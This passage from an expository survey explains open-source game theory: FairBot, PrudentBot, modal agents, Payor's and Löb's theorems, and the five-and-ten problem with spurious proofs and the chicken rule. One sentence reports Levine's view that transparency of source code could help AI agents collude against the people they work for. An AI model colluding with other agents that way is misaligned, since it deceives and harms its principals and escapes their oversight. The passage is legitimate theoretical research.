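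After writing down his constructions, Payor found that the same method proves Löb's theorem, and wrote that they might be closer to it than he had thought. In a later note on the post, he returned to the view that they have a better foundation, but said he could not yet explain why.

### Versions with probabilities

FairBot acts on whether it finds a proof, so an agent that is merely confident that its opponent will cooperate needs a different rule. Löb's theorem fails if □ stands for high confidence instead of provability. Let □x mean that the agent gives x a probability above 0.9, and suppose it gives x a probability of 0.01. The agent can still be almost certain of □x → x, because it is almost certain that □x is false. Then □(□x → x) holds but □x does not, which violates the internal form of Löb's theorem.

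Abram Demski asked in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) whether Payor's lemma fares better. The main obstacle is D2. If x and x → y each have probability 0.91, the probability of y may be as low as 0.82, so both premises can pass the threshold of 0.9 while the conclusion does not. But line 2 of Payor's proof needs only a weaker rule than D2, namely that if x → y is provable, then so is □x → □y. This rule holds if the theory can prove that y is at least as probable as x whenever it proves x → y. Kurahashi's proof of provable Σ1-completeness relies on the same kind of rule.

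Demski derived the lemma from this rule and a probabilistic version of D1, but left open whether his assumptions fit with a sensible theory of probability. Giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies both rules but is useless to an agent. Adding the usual laws of probability risks contradiction, because the language can express sentences that refer to their own probability, including a probabilistic version of the liar paradox.

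Yudhister Kumar tried to close this gap in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023). He used a logic that Paul Christiano and others had designed to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. Each agent has its own confidence threshold, and the whole group cooperates when the evidence passes the highest one. His argument treats "provable" and "has probability 1" as interchangeable. They generally aren't, because a probability distribution concentrated on a single model of a theory gives probability 1 to everything true in that model, provable or not. The probabilities in this logic are also uncomputable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", though he stood by some of its intuitions.

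In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because the difference between PA and PA+1 can determine whether two agents cooperate, even if both are nearly certain that the two theories are sound. FairBots avoid this problem because their theories need only share a common core. Demski is mainly concerned with a more general procedure, in which an agent searches for the best consequence it can prove of each action. He considers Payor's lemma more promising for agents with probabilistic beliefs, but he had not found a corresponding procedure for them. Critch's rule does not provide one, because it requires a game in which one action already counts as cooperating.

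The question was still open in 2026. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited that May, lists a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility. Levine points to a different approach, logical induction, which assigns changing probabilities to sentences while a slower process looks for proofs. The probabilities act like market prices, and no efficient trading strategy with bounded risk can make unlimited profits from them. An agent could use them to estimate whether its opponent will cooperate, but it would still need a decision rule that uses the estimate and leads to mutual cooperation.

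### Reading and trusting source code

All these results assume that each player receives the other's true source code. In most real interactions, a player cannot read its opponent's code, or cannot be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. If an opponent shows FairBot a copy of FairBot's code but runs DefectBot, FairBot correctly proves that the code it was shown would cooperate with it, so it cooperates and gets 0.

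Barasz and colleagues accept the objection. They ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the setup, and people's ability to read one another bears only "the slightest analogy" to it. Governments and corporations may be closer, but applying the results to them would not be straightforward either. They claim that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. LaVictoire's announcement defends the idealisation as a normal first step in mathematics, after which researchers can add complications one at a time.

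This reply gives up any immediate application, but the result is still of theoretical interest. Barasz and colleagues mention that Ken Binmore analysed games between machines that know each other's code numbers in the 1980s, and still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. In that setting, FairBot can cooperate without copying its opponent and without any risk of exploitation.

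Levine thinks the assumption suits software better than people, who have to judge intentions from tone of voice and facial expressions, or rely on contracts, treaties and audits. He adds that such transparency could help AI agents collude against the people they work for. Having access to a program does not guarantee understanding it. Levine observes that engineers often cannot tell how the AI systems they have trained produce their outputs, and a FairBot facing such a system would need a proof about its behaviour.

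## PrudentBot and proofs that no proof exists

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 where defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, and compare it to a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so with suitable payoffs the host is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates. Nobody would go out and infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. They add that if the virus could predict its host's behaviour, the host might have reason to bargain with it. CooperateBot doesn't predict its opponent's behaviour, so FairBot gains nothing by cooperating with it.

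They therefore define a second agent, PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. The DefectBot test adds no risk, since it can only make PrudentBot defect more often.

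### Why the test uses PA+1

FairBot's defection against DefectBot is equivalent to Con(PA), the claim that no PA-proof of a contradiction exists. Σ1-completeness does not guarantee that PA proves claims of this kind, and PA does not prove Con(PA). If PrudentBot used PA to test whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, FairBot would therefore fail the test, as would every other opponent that defects against DefectBot only because it finds no PA-proof.

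PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The sentence "PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot" is Σ1 because it asserts that a proof exists. It is also true, so PA proves it. PA can therefore confirm that FairBot passes the test, even though PA cannot prove that FairBot defects.

A sentence φ is provable in PA+1 exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ. Writing PB(X) for "PrudentBot cooperates with X", and FB and DB for FairBot and DefectBot, PrudentBot's rule becomes

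PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

When X is FairBot, PA proves the part after ∧, so the rule reduces to PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB). FairBot's own rule is FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). Each agent's cooperation therefore depends on a proof that the other cooperates, as with two FairBots, so both cooperate.

PrudentBot also meets its own requirement that PA+1 prove the opponent defects against DefectBot. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 proves that no such proof exists. The rule for two PrudentBots therefore reduces to PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), and by Löb's theorem they cooperate.

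### Calculating outcomes on a chain of worlds

Evaluating formulas in a series of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on finds these outcomes more quickly than writing proofs. The ordinary connectives work as usual within each world, and □φ holds at world n if φ holds at every world below n.

No world lies below world 0, so □φ holds there for every φ, including ⊥. The sentence □⊥ fails from world 1 onwards, because ⊥ fails at world 0. The sentence □□⊥ holds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 onwards. In general, ⊥ preceded by k boxes holds at exactly the worlds below k.

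These worlds come from the finite trees in Solovay's proof. A point's height is the length of the longest path from it to the top. Whether a formula without variables is true at a point depends only on that height, so we can merge all points of the same height into one world. By Solovay's theorem, PA proves a formula without variables exactly when it holds at every world. PA+k proves that ⊥ preceded by k boxes is false, which excludes the worlds below k. PA+k therefore proves exactly those such formulas that hold at every world from k upwards.

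The truth value of every such formula eventually stops changing at higher worlds. A boxed formula can change only from true to false, because if φ fails at one world, □φ fails at all higher ones. In a match between two agents, the boxes that hold at world n determine the actions there, and those boxes and actions together determine the boxes at world n + 1. So once two neighbouring worlds agree on every box, nothing changes at higher worlds. The final values give the actual outcome, since all the theories PA+k are sound. In the online announcement of their paper, Barasz and colleagues describe this as the outcome in the model where PA is consistent, PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and so on.

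In the table, C means that the agent named first cooperates, and D means that it defects. The last row is for a variant V of PrudentBot that uses PA for both searches.

| Match | Condition for cooperating | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D |
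| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | □PB(PB) | C | C | C |
| V against V | □V(V) ∧ □¬□⊥ | C | D | D |

FairBot's action against DefectBot settles at world 1, so PA+1 proves that it defects and PA does not.

PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot settles at world 2. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the action depends only on the DefectBot test. The test ignores world 0, where its premise ¬□⊥ is false. At world n, an opponent passes if it defects against DefectBot at every world from 1 to n − 1. At worlds 0 and 1 there are no such worlds to check, so CooperateBot passes. From world 2 onward, the test includes world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails and PrudentBot defects. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot therefore requires PA+2.

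When PrudentBot plays itself, the test again ignores world 0, the only world where PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot. The variant V's test includes world 0. V also cooperates with DefectBot there, so its copy fails the test at every higher world, and the two copies defect. V defects against FairBot for the same reason. It can still cooperate with some programs that compare texts, such as one that defects only if its opponent's code is DefectBot's, because PA proves what that program does against both V and DefectBot.

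Using PA+1 for both searches does not help. Such an agent would cooperate with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, but the test would exclude only world 0, so two copies would defect from world 2 onwards. As Barasz and colleagues point out, the DefectBot test has to use a stronger theory than the other search.

The program that Barasz and colleagues wrote to settle such matches also uses worlds instead of proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that it can run tournaments between dozens of agents.

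### Opponents that PrudentBot misjudges

Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online reference page, states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. If this means that PrudentBot does at least as well against every opponent, it is false. A counterexample is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. It cooperates with DefectBot if PA+1 is inconsistent, a condition equivalent to □□⊥, so it cooperates at world 1 and fails PrudentBot's test. PrudentBot and this FairBot therefore defect against each other and get 1 each. The original FairBot and this FairBot cooperate and get 2 each.

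Running the test in PA+2 solves this case, because the test then excludes world 1 as well. Barasz and colleagues note that using PA+n with a much larger n would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

PrudentBot can also cooperate unnecessarily. A program that cooperates with everyone except DefectBot passes the test, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2, even though that program would also have cooperated with almost any defector.

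It is less clear whether PrudentBot works when proofs have a maximum length. Barasz and colleagues claim that all their theorems hold for such agents with the right parameters, but Critch, Dennis and Russell list the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty for programs that all search in one fixed system. In that system, a proof that a search of length k has failed may itself need more than k symbols, and whether it fits depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. Searching in PA+1 would avoid part of this difficulty, since the axiom Con(PA) rules out contradictions of every length.

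### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, which Barasz and colleagues define in stages called ranks. An agent X has rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of lower rank and a GL formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where every variable of φ occurs inside a box. An agent of rank 0 uses no other agents, so its action depends only on what PA proves about how the opponent treats it. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its rule mentions DefectBot.

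The ranks prevent an infinite regress. To find out what two PrudentBots do against each other, we first calculate what PrudentBot does against DefectBot, and that depends only on how DefectBot acts. This leaves one equation in which the unknown action occurs only inside boxes, and by GL's fixed-point theorem the equation has exactly one solution. On the chain of worlds, an agent's action at world n depends only on actions at lower worlds, so we can calculate the actions in order from world 0 without assuming the result. Without the boxes, one agent could copy its opponent's action while the other did the opposite, and no pair of actions would satisfy both rules.

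The definition also explains why modal agents respond only to an opponent's behaviour. If PA proves that two opponents always act alike, their actions are interchangeable in φ, even inside boxes.

An agent called JustBot shows how much this depends on the class of opponents. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two agents are equivalent and no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares texts could cooperate only with FairBot's exact code. JustBot would find a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, so it would cooperate and get 0.

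In games with more than two actions, an agent needs one formula per action, and *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* requires GL to prove that exactly one of them holds.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

The choice of DefectBot for the test looks arbitrary. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, two readers call it hacky, and one of them argues that the relevant question is whether the opponent would defect against PrudentBot if PrudentBot defected.

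The post's author proposed an agent that asks this directly. Let P mean that the agent cooperates and X that its opponent does. The agent cooperates if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate given a proof of P, and would defect given a proof of ¬P:

P ↔ □(□P → X) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬X).

This fails against FairBot. Everything is provable at world 0, so □¬P holds there, yet FairBot cooperates. The second box is therefore false from world 1 upwards, and both agents defect. The author found the problem in the discussion and called it apparently fatal, because the reasoning requires PA to be consistent in the hypothetical case as well as in reality.

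Barasz and colleagues prove that no agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, so extra consistency assumptions cannot make the idea work. Suppose X has rank 0 and FairBot cooperates with it. Then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. A rank 0 agent's rule has no other input, so X must treat the two opponents alike and cooperate with both.

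The proposed agent refers to its own action as well as its opponent's, but the fixed-point theorem can eliminate the references to its own action, so the agent still has rank 0. A modal agent that mutually cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot must therefore consider how its opponents act against another agent.

### Obstacles to an optimal agent

Arbital lists three things one might want from an ideal player: it is never exploited, it cooperates whenever mutual cooperation is possible, and it exploits its opponent whenever it can. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, some opponent defects against X and cooperates with all other programs.

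Modal agents cannot punish X for its text, as that opponent does, but they can punish its behaviour. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. An agent gets more than 1 against TrollBot only if it cooperates with DefectBot, and it then gets 0 instead of 1 against DefectBot, so no agent can do best against both. TrollBot even defects against itself, because its cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥ and its cooperation with itself is equivalent to □□⊥.

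Barasz and colleagues reply that one should not expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot in practice. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" for likely opponents, which either ignore predictions or respond to them sensibly. They have no formal account of which opponents are likely.

This reply works less well for WaitFairBot, which does not care how its opponent treats anyone else. For each number K there is a version W_K with the rule

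W_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W_K)),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. On the chain, W_K defects at worlds 0 to K. At a higher world n, it cooperates if X cooperates with it at every world from K to n − 1. It is a FairBot that starts late.

Any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with W_K once K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues left out the proof because it became too long, but the chain gives a short one:

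1. X's action against DefectBot settles at some world N, so X defects against DefectBot at every world from N upwards.
2. X's action at world K depends only on how its opponent acts at lower worlds. At those worlds W_K defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does.
3. X therefore treats W_K at world K exactly as it treats DefectBot. If K is at least N, X defects.
4. W_K cooperates at a higher world only if X cooperated at world K, so W_K never cooperates.

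For any particular K, a FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) ignores worlds 0 to K and achieves mutual cooperation with W_K. But that agent fails against versions with a larger K. Since cooperating with DefectBot lowers an agent's payoff by 1, no modal agent avoids both losses.

### Later work on optimality

Barasz and colleagues left open whether any modal agent meets a natural, nontrivial criterion of optimality. They developed their paper at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A note on Arbital's page, written from MIRI's perspective, concludes that the evidence points away from any "deeply useful" form of optimality. The note's author had come to see modal agents as an illustration of basic ideas in decision theory and had moved on to logical induction.

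Single-player problems avoid opponents like TrollBot but can still reward an agent for something other than its action. Comments on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* discuss a set of problems, one for each action, where the agent wins only if PA, or a stronger PA+M, proves that it takes that action. An agent that takes the right action still loses if the theory is too weak to prove that it does. One commenter believes that a single decision procedure can win at all of these problems only under certain conditions.

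Duclaux and colleagues instead fix a list of programs and study which do well against the others. Their main list has eight programs, including a FairBot with a limit on proof length but not PrudentBot. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players choose this FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common, and every population that started from a random mix of the eight ended in full cooperation. In some populations only FairBot survived, but in most it survived alongside CooperateBot and a third cooperative program. They acknowledge that the results depend on the list. Adding PrudentBot could change them, since it gets 3 from every CooperateBot it meets.

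## The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It has its own source code and that of a program U, which returns 5 if the agent takes the 5 and 10 if it takes the 10. The agent searches for PA-proofs of sentences of the form "if I take a, I get u" and picks the action with the highest proven u. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that, even with no uncertainty and no opponent, such an agent can take the 5 because it has a valid proof that taking the 10 yields nothing. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that such proofs are a danger to proof-based agents.

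Below, A = 5 is the sentence that the agent takes 5, and U = 10 is the sentence that it gets 10.

### Conditionals about the action not taken

Suppose the agent halts after taking 5. Then A = 5 is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA also proves that a program has only one output, so it proves A ≠ 10. It therefore proves every conditional with the premise A = 10, including A = 10 → U = 0, A = 10 → U = 10, and A = 10 → U = 1,000,000. If the agent takes 10 instead, PA proves every conditional with the premise A = 5.

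Every agent that halts therefore has absurd but provable conditionals about the actions it does not take. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls them "silly" and concedes that he cannot say exactly how they differ from serious ones. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents are meant to formalise.)

This is harmless if the agent acts before it finds such a proof. The obvious proof of A = 5 traces the agent's run step by step, including its whole search, and Slepnev (2012) points out in the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits* that this proof is too long for the agent to find. But Löb's theorem shows that there can be a spurious proof that the agent finds before acting.

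### A self-fulfilling proof

Demski and Garrabrant's agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. Let S be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0". If the search finds every proof there is, PA proves □S → S as follows:

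1. Assume □S. The search then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so A = 5.
2. By the code of U, U = 5, so the first half of S holds.
3. The agent has only one output, so A ≠ 10, and the second half of S holds because its premise is false.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes 5, which makes S true. The agent never believes anything false, and Demski and Garrabrant note that further thought would not correct the error.

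PA also proves the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10, directly from the code of U. The agent doesn't act on this proof, because its rule uses only proofs that favor taking 5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take 5 if it finds such a proof and 10 otherwise.

An earlier example puts the same bias in a separate program. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from a program Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Q searches only for a proof that taking 5 yields 5 and that doing anything else yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, Q finds it, the agent takes 5, and the statement is true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Vladimir Nesov commented that Q differs from a normal proof searcher only in ignoring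 the natural proofs, and that this is enough to make the conclusions of the proofs it looks for true. An agent that checks every proof it receives can still end up taking whichever action the supplier of the proofs chooses.

### What the argument assumes about the search

Step 1 goes from "S has a proof" to "the agent takes 5", which requires the search to reach the proof. If the agent examines only proofs of at most k characters, the assumption is □ₖS instead of □S, and the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which holds only when k is large enough. With a very small k, Demski and Garrabrant's agent finds nothing and takes 10 by default.

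Step 1 also requires that the agent not first find another proof that leads it to take 10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent meets this condition in any search order, since every proof it acts on leads it to take 5. A fairer agent would accept the first proof it finds for any x and y and take the better action. For this agent, PA can prove □S → S only if it can prove that a proof of S would come before any proof that leads the agent to take 10. If the agent looks at short proofs first, it quickly finds the natural proof that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. It then takes 10, so S is false, and PA does not prove □S → S.

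A reader of Slepnev's post tried to design a universe that traps this fairer kind of agent without using a biased searcher. cousin_it objected that the Löb argument fails there because the agent "could find a different proof earlier". The reader offered several revisions, but the thread ends without an agreed proof.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, works out how the search order matters. His agent has a provability oracle, so it finds a proof whenever there is one. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first payoff u for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get u". It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

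The stored payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. PA proves the true payoff from the code of the universe. If PA also proves a different payoff for the same action, it proves that the agent doesn't take that action. It then proves every payoff for the action, so the agent stores the first one it tests. The table applies this result to the five-and-ten problem.

| First payoff tested for taking 5 | First payoff tested for taking 10 | Action taken |
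|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | the one that the tie-breaking rule favours |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |

In the first row, suppose PA proves A ≠ 10. Then it proves A = 10 → U = 0, so the agent stores 0 for taking 10. It stores 5 for taking 5, so it takes 5. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10.

In the second row, a tie-breaking rule that favours 10 leads to the right action for a bad reason. PA then proves A ≠ 5, and the agent stores a spurious payoff of 0 for taking 5.

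In the third row, the agent first tests a payoff of 100, which neither action has. It can store 100 for an action only if PA proves that the agent does not take that action. If it stored 100 for either action, it would take an action with that stored payoff, which is impossible because PA is sound. The agent therefore stores the true payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes 10.

Benson-Tilsen proves that testing the highest conceivable payoff first is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take.

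### Searching to the limit before choosing

The agent in Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* avoids the trap without an oracle, because it searches all proofs up to its length limit before it chooses. If the limit is high enough to include the natural proofs, the agent finds A = 10 → U = 10. Even if it also found A = 10 → U = 0, the lower payoff would not affect its choice.

A proof that overstates the payoff can't make the agent choose wrongly either. If the highest payoff it found came from A = 5 → U = 100, the agent would take 5 and get 5, so PA would have proved a false sentence. Acting on a conditional makes its premise true, so if PA is sound, the agent must receive the payoff that the conditional states. The Löb argument therefore fails at step 1, because if S had a proof within the limit, the agent would find it but still take 10.

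The weakness is the limit, which has to be long enough for the natural proofs. Slepnev later called it a "magic constant" because nothing in the universe program determines its value. Without a limit, the agent would need another stopping rule, and it might stop at a spurious conditional before reaching the genuine one.

### Trusting the shortest proof

In the simple universe above, the natural proofs are very short, so an agent that looks at short proofs first takes 10. But the natural proof has to follow the computation in U, whereas a spurious proof can skip it. In Slepnev's example, the universe runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the 10, which lengthens the natural proof and leaves the spurious one about as short as before. The agent's designer could also accidentally cause the agent to find a spurious proof first, for instance by having it start with actions likely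 to have short proofs.

*A model of UDT without proof limits* adds a safeguard. The agent first finds one proof of what each action yields. If the longest has length L, the agent then searches all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ for one that refutes an action, and takes that action if it finds one. Suppose the first stage produced a spurious proof that taking 10 yields 0. The natural proof that it yields 10 is probably shorter than 10ᴸ, and the two together refute A = 10. The agent would then take 10, contradicting that refutation, so if PA is sound the first stage never produces the spurious proof.

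This safeguard fails when the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. Slepnev expected someone could construct such a case but had not found one. He also accepted that the safeguard depends on how the universe program is written, so it might work for one program and fail for another that always returns the same value as the first.

Proof length could instead define which conditionals are serious. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested that P → Q is silly if either ¬P or Q has a shorter proof than P → Q. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

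*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case that is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the system. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves A = 1 → U = 0:

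1. Assume A = 1. By the agent's rule, PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
2. A = 1 is equivalent to a statement of the form □φ, so by D3 PA also proves A = 1, and hence U = 10.
3. U = 10 implies that PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U = 0.

The agent takes action 2, but PA does not prove A ≠ 1, because that would mean proving that a certain sentence has no proof. So there is no proof of A ≠ 1 whose length we could use to show that this conditional is silly.

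### Acting at random

An agent that uses probabilities runs into a similar problem. To evaluate taking 10, it might calculate the probability of each payoff given A = 10. If the agent is certain that A ≠ 10, the calculation divides zero by zero.

If an agent is uncertain about its own action, its conditional probabilities are well defined but not necessarily reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent can expect many other things to go wrong, so the agent judges going right to be bad and keeps going left for this reason alone. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the same spurious proof for the case in which it does.

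A stronger repair, epsilon-exploration, makes the agent actually take each action with some small probability. If it faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, it will sometimes take the 10 and see that it gets 10. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers agents that use logical induction and treats exploration as the probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule. If a trader's bets in the underlying market keep the agent from taking an action, the trader never loses money on those bets.

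Demski and Garrabrant object that exploration shows only what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing rarely and at random might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think it worth punishing, but an agent with a regular policy of stealing would not get the job.

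Slepnev's objection concerns copies of the agent. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent is run twice, first to make the prediction and then to make the choice. It normally takes both boxes, but each run independently switches to the other action with probability ε. The prediction is then one box with probability only ε, whatever happens in the second run. Taking one box has an expected payoff of ε × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, so the agent keeps taking both.

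If the two calls share the same random switch, the agent learns that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. But as cousin_it points out, anyone who sets up a shared switch has already told the agent where its copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

### Separating the agent from its world

The five-and-ten problem looks trivial to an outsider, who substitutes 5 and then 10 for the agent's output and compares the results. Several readers of Slepnev's posts suggested that the agent do the same, treating its own output as an unknown and ignoring its source code. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* develops a version of this idea in which the agent considers, for each action, a copy of itself changed only to take that action in the current decision. The agent then looks for a proof that one of these copies does best. The copies are different programs from the original, so a proof that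 the original agent does not take 10 implies nothing absurd about the copy that does.

The difficulty is that the universe program U may not mark where the agent is. In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a reader proposed rewriting U as a function of the agent, and Slepnev replied that this can be done in many ways. One rewriting ignores its argument and repeats the original program. If U contains the agent and a slightly altered but equivalent copy, another rewriting might replace only one of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that used this rewriting would defect against its equivalent copy.

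*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers drawing the separation as a graph in which one node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm and every copy depends on that node. It concedes that it is not yet clear how to represent such logical connections in a graph.

Proof search is attractive because an agent can discover its connections to the rest of the universe by proving that some other part always returns the same output as it does. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that in his simple universes the agent could get the right payoffs by evaluating other programs in its place. He keeps the more dangerous conditionals about the agent's own action because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their copies by deduction. Demski and Garrabrant say that dividing the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it is "most of the work", and that this division has already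 been made when a decision problem is stated from outside.

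## An agent with a provability oracle

Spurious proofs threaten an ordinary program because, if the program halts, PA proves what it does and so refutes every action it doesn't take. In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov avoided this problem with an agent that calls an oracle, an idealised device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence. The agent chooses so that PA cannot refute any of its options. Such an oracle cannot be built. Slepnev wanted to define the correct decision without limits on computation, which he treats as a separate problem from building an efficient decision-maker.

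### Provability oracles and halting oracles

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent an oracle that reports whether a given program ever halts, which the agent uses only to find out what PA proves. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* shows that a halting oracle and a provability oracle for PA can each be used to compute the other's answers.

A halting oracle can decide whether PA proves φ. One writes a program that goes through all PA-proofs and halts if it reaches a proof of φ, then asks the oracle whether this program halts.

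Conversely, an agent with a provability oracle can decide whether a program halts by asking the oracle whether PA proves that the program halts. Since PA is Σ1-complete and Σ1-sound, it proves this exactly when the program halts.

One reader objected that PA leaves many halting questions open, but the method does not need PA to settle them. For example, PA does not prove that a search for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 runs forever. The method needs only the fact that PA does not prove that the search halts, which the oracle supplies.

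The method fails for a theory too weak to describe runs of programs. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, so an oracle for it would add nothing to what an ordinary computer can compute.

A provability oracle for PA can also report what much stronger theories prove, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent can find out whether ZFC proves φ by asking the oracle whether PA proves that a search for a ZFC-proof of φ succeeds. For example, "ZFC proves Con(PA)" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA only lacks the further step from that sentence to Con(PA) itself.

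### Programs that call an oracle

When an ordinary program halts, a finite computation can check the record of its run. The record of a program with an oracle also contains the oracle's answers. A yes answer means that a proof exists, which is a Σ1 claim, but a no answer means that no proof exists, which is a Π1 claim that no finite computation can check in general. So "the agent takes action 1" need not be a Σ1 sentence, and Σ1-completeness does not guarantee that PA proves it when it is true.

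PA can still express statements about the output of an agent that uses an oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses a formula that holds of a program and a number exactly when the program, given a halting oracle, halts and returns that number. The agent can therefore ask what PA proves about the agent's own output.

A halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, meaning those that don't call the oracle. The agent asks it only whether a search for a proof halts. That search is an ordinary program, even if the sentence it tries to prove is about the agent. This answers one reader's doubt that the oracle could help with questions about programs that call it.

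### The chicken rule and Newcomb's problem

Let A be the agent's action and U the payoff that the universe program returns. The agent knows the code of both, and proceeds as follows:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

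Step 1 is the chicken rule. Slepnev calls it "playing chicken with the universe" because the agent is ready to do the opposite of whatever PA proves about it. Nesov stated the rule some months earlier for agents without an oracle, and later saw that an oracle gives a much cleaner result.

In Slepnev's program version of Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking the opaque box alone and action 2 is taking both boxes. The agent takes one box, by the following argument:

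1. As before, PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000 from the code of U alone.
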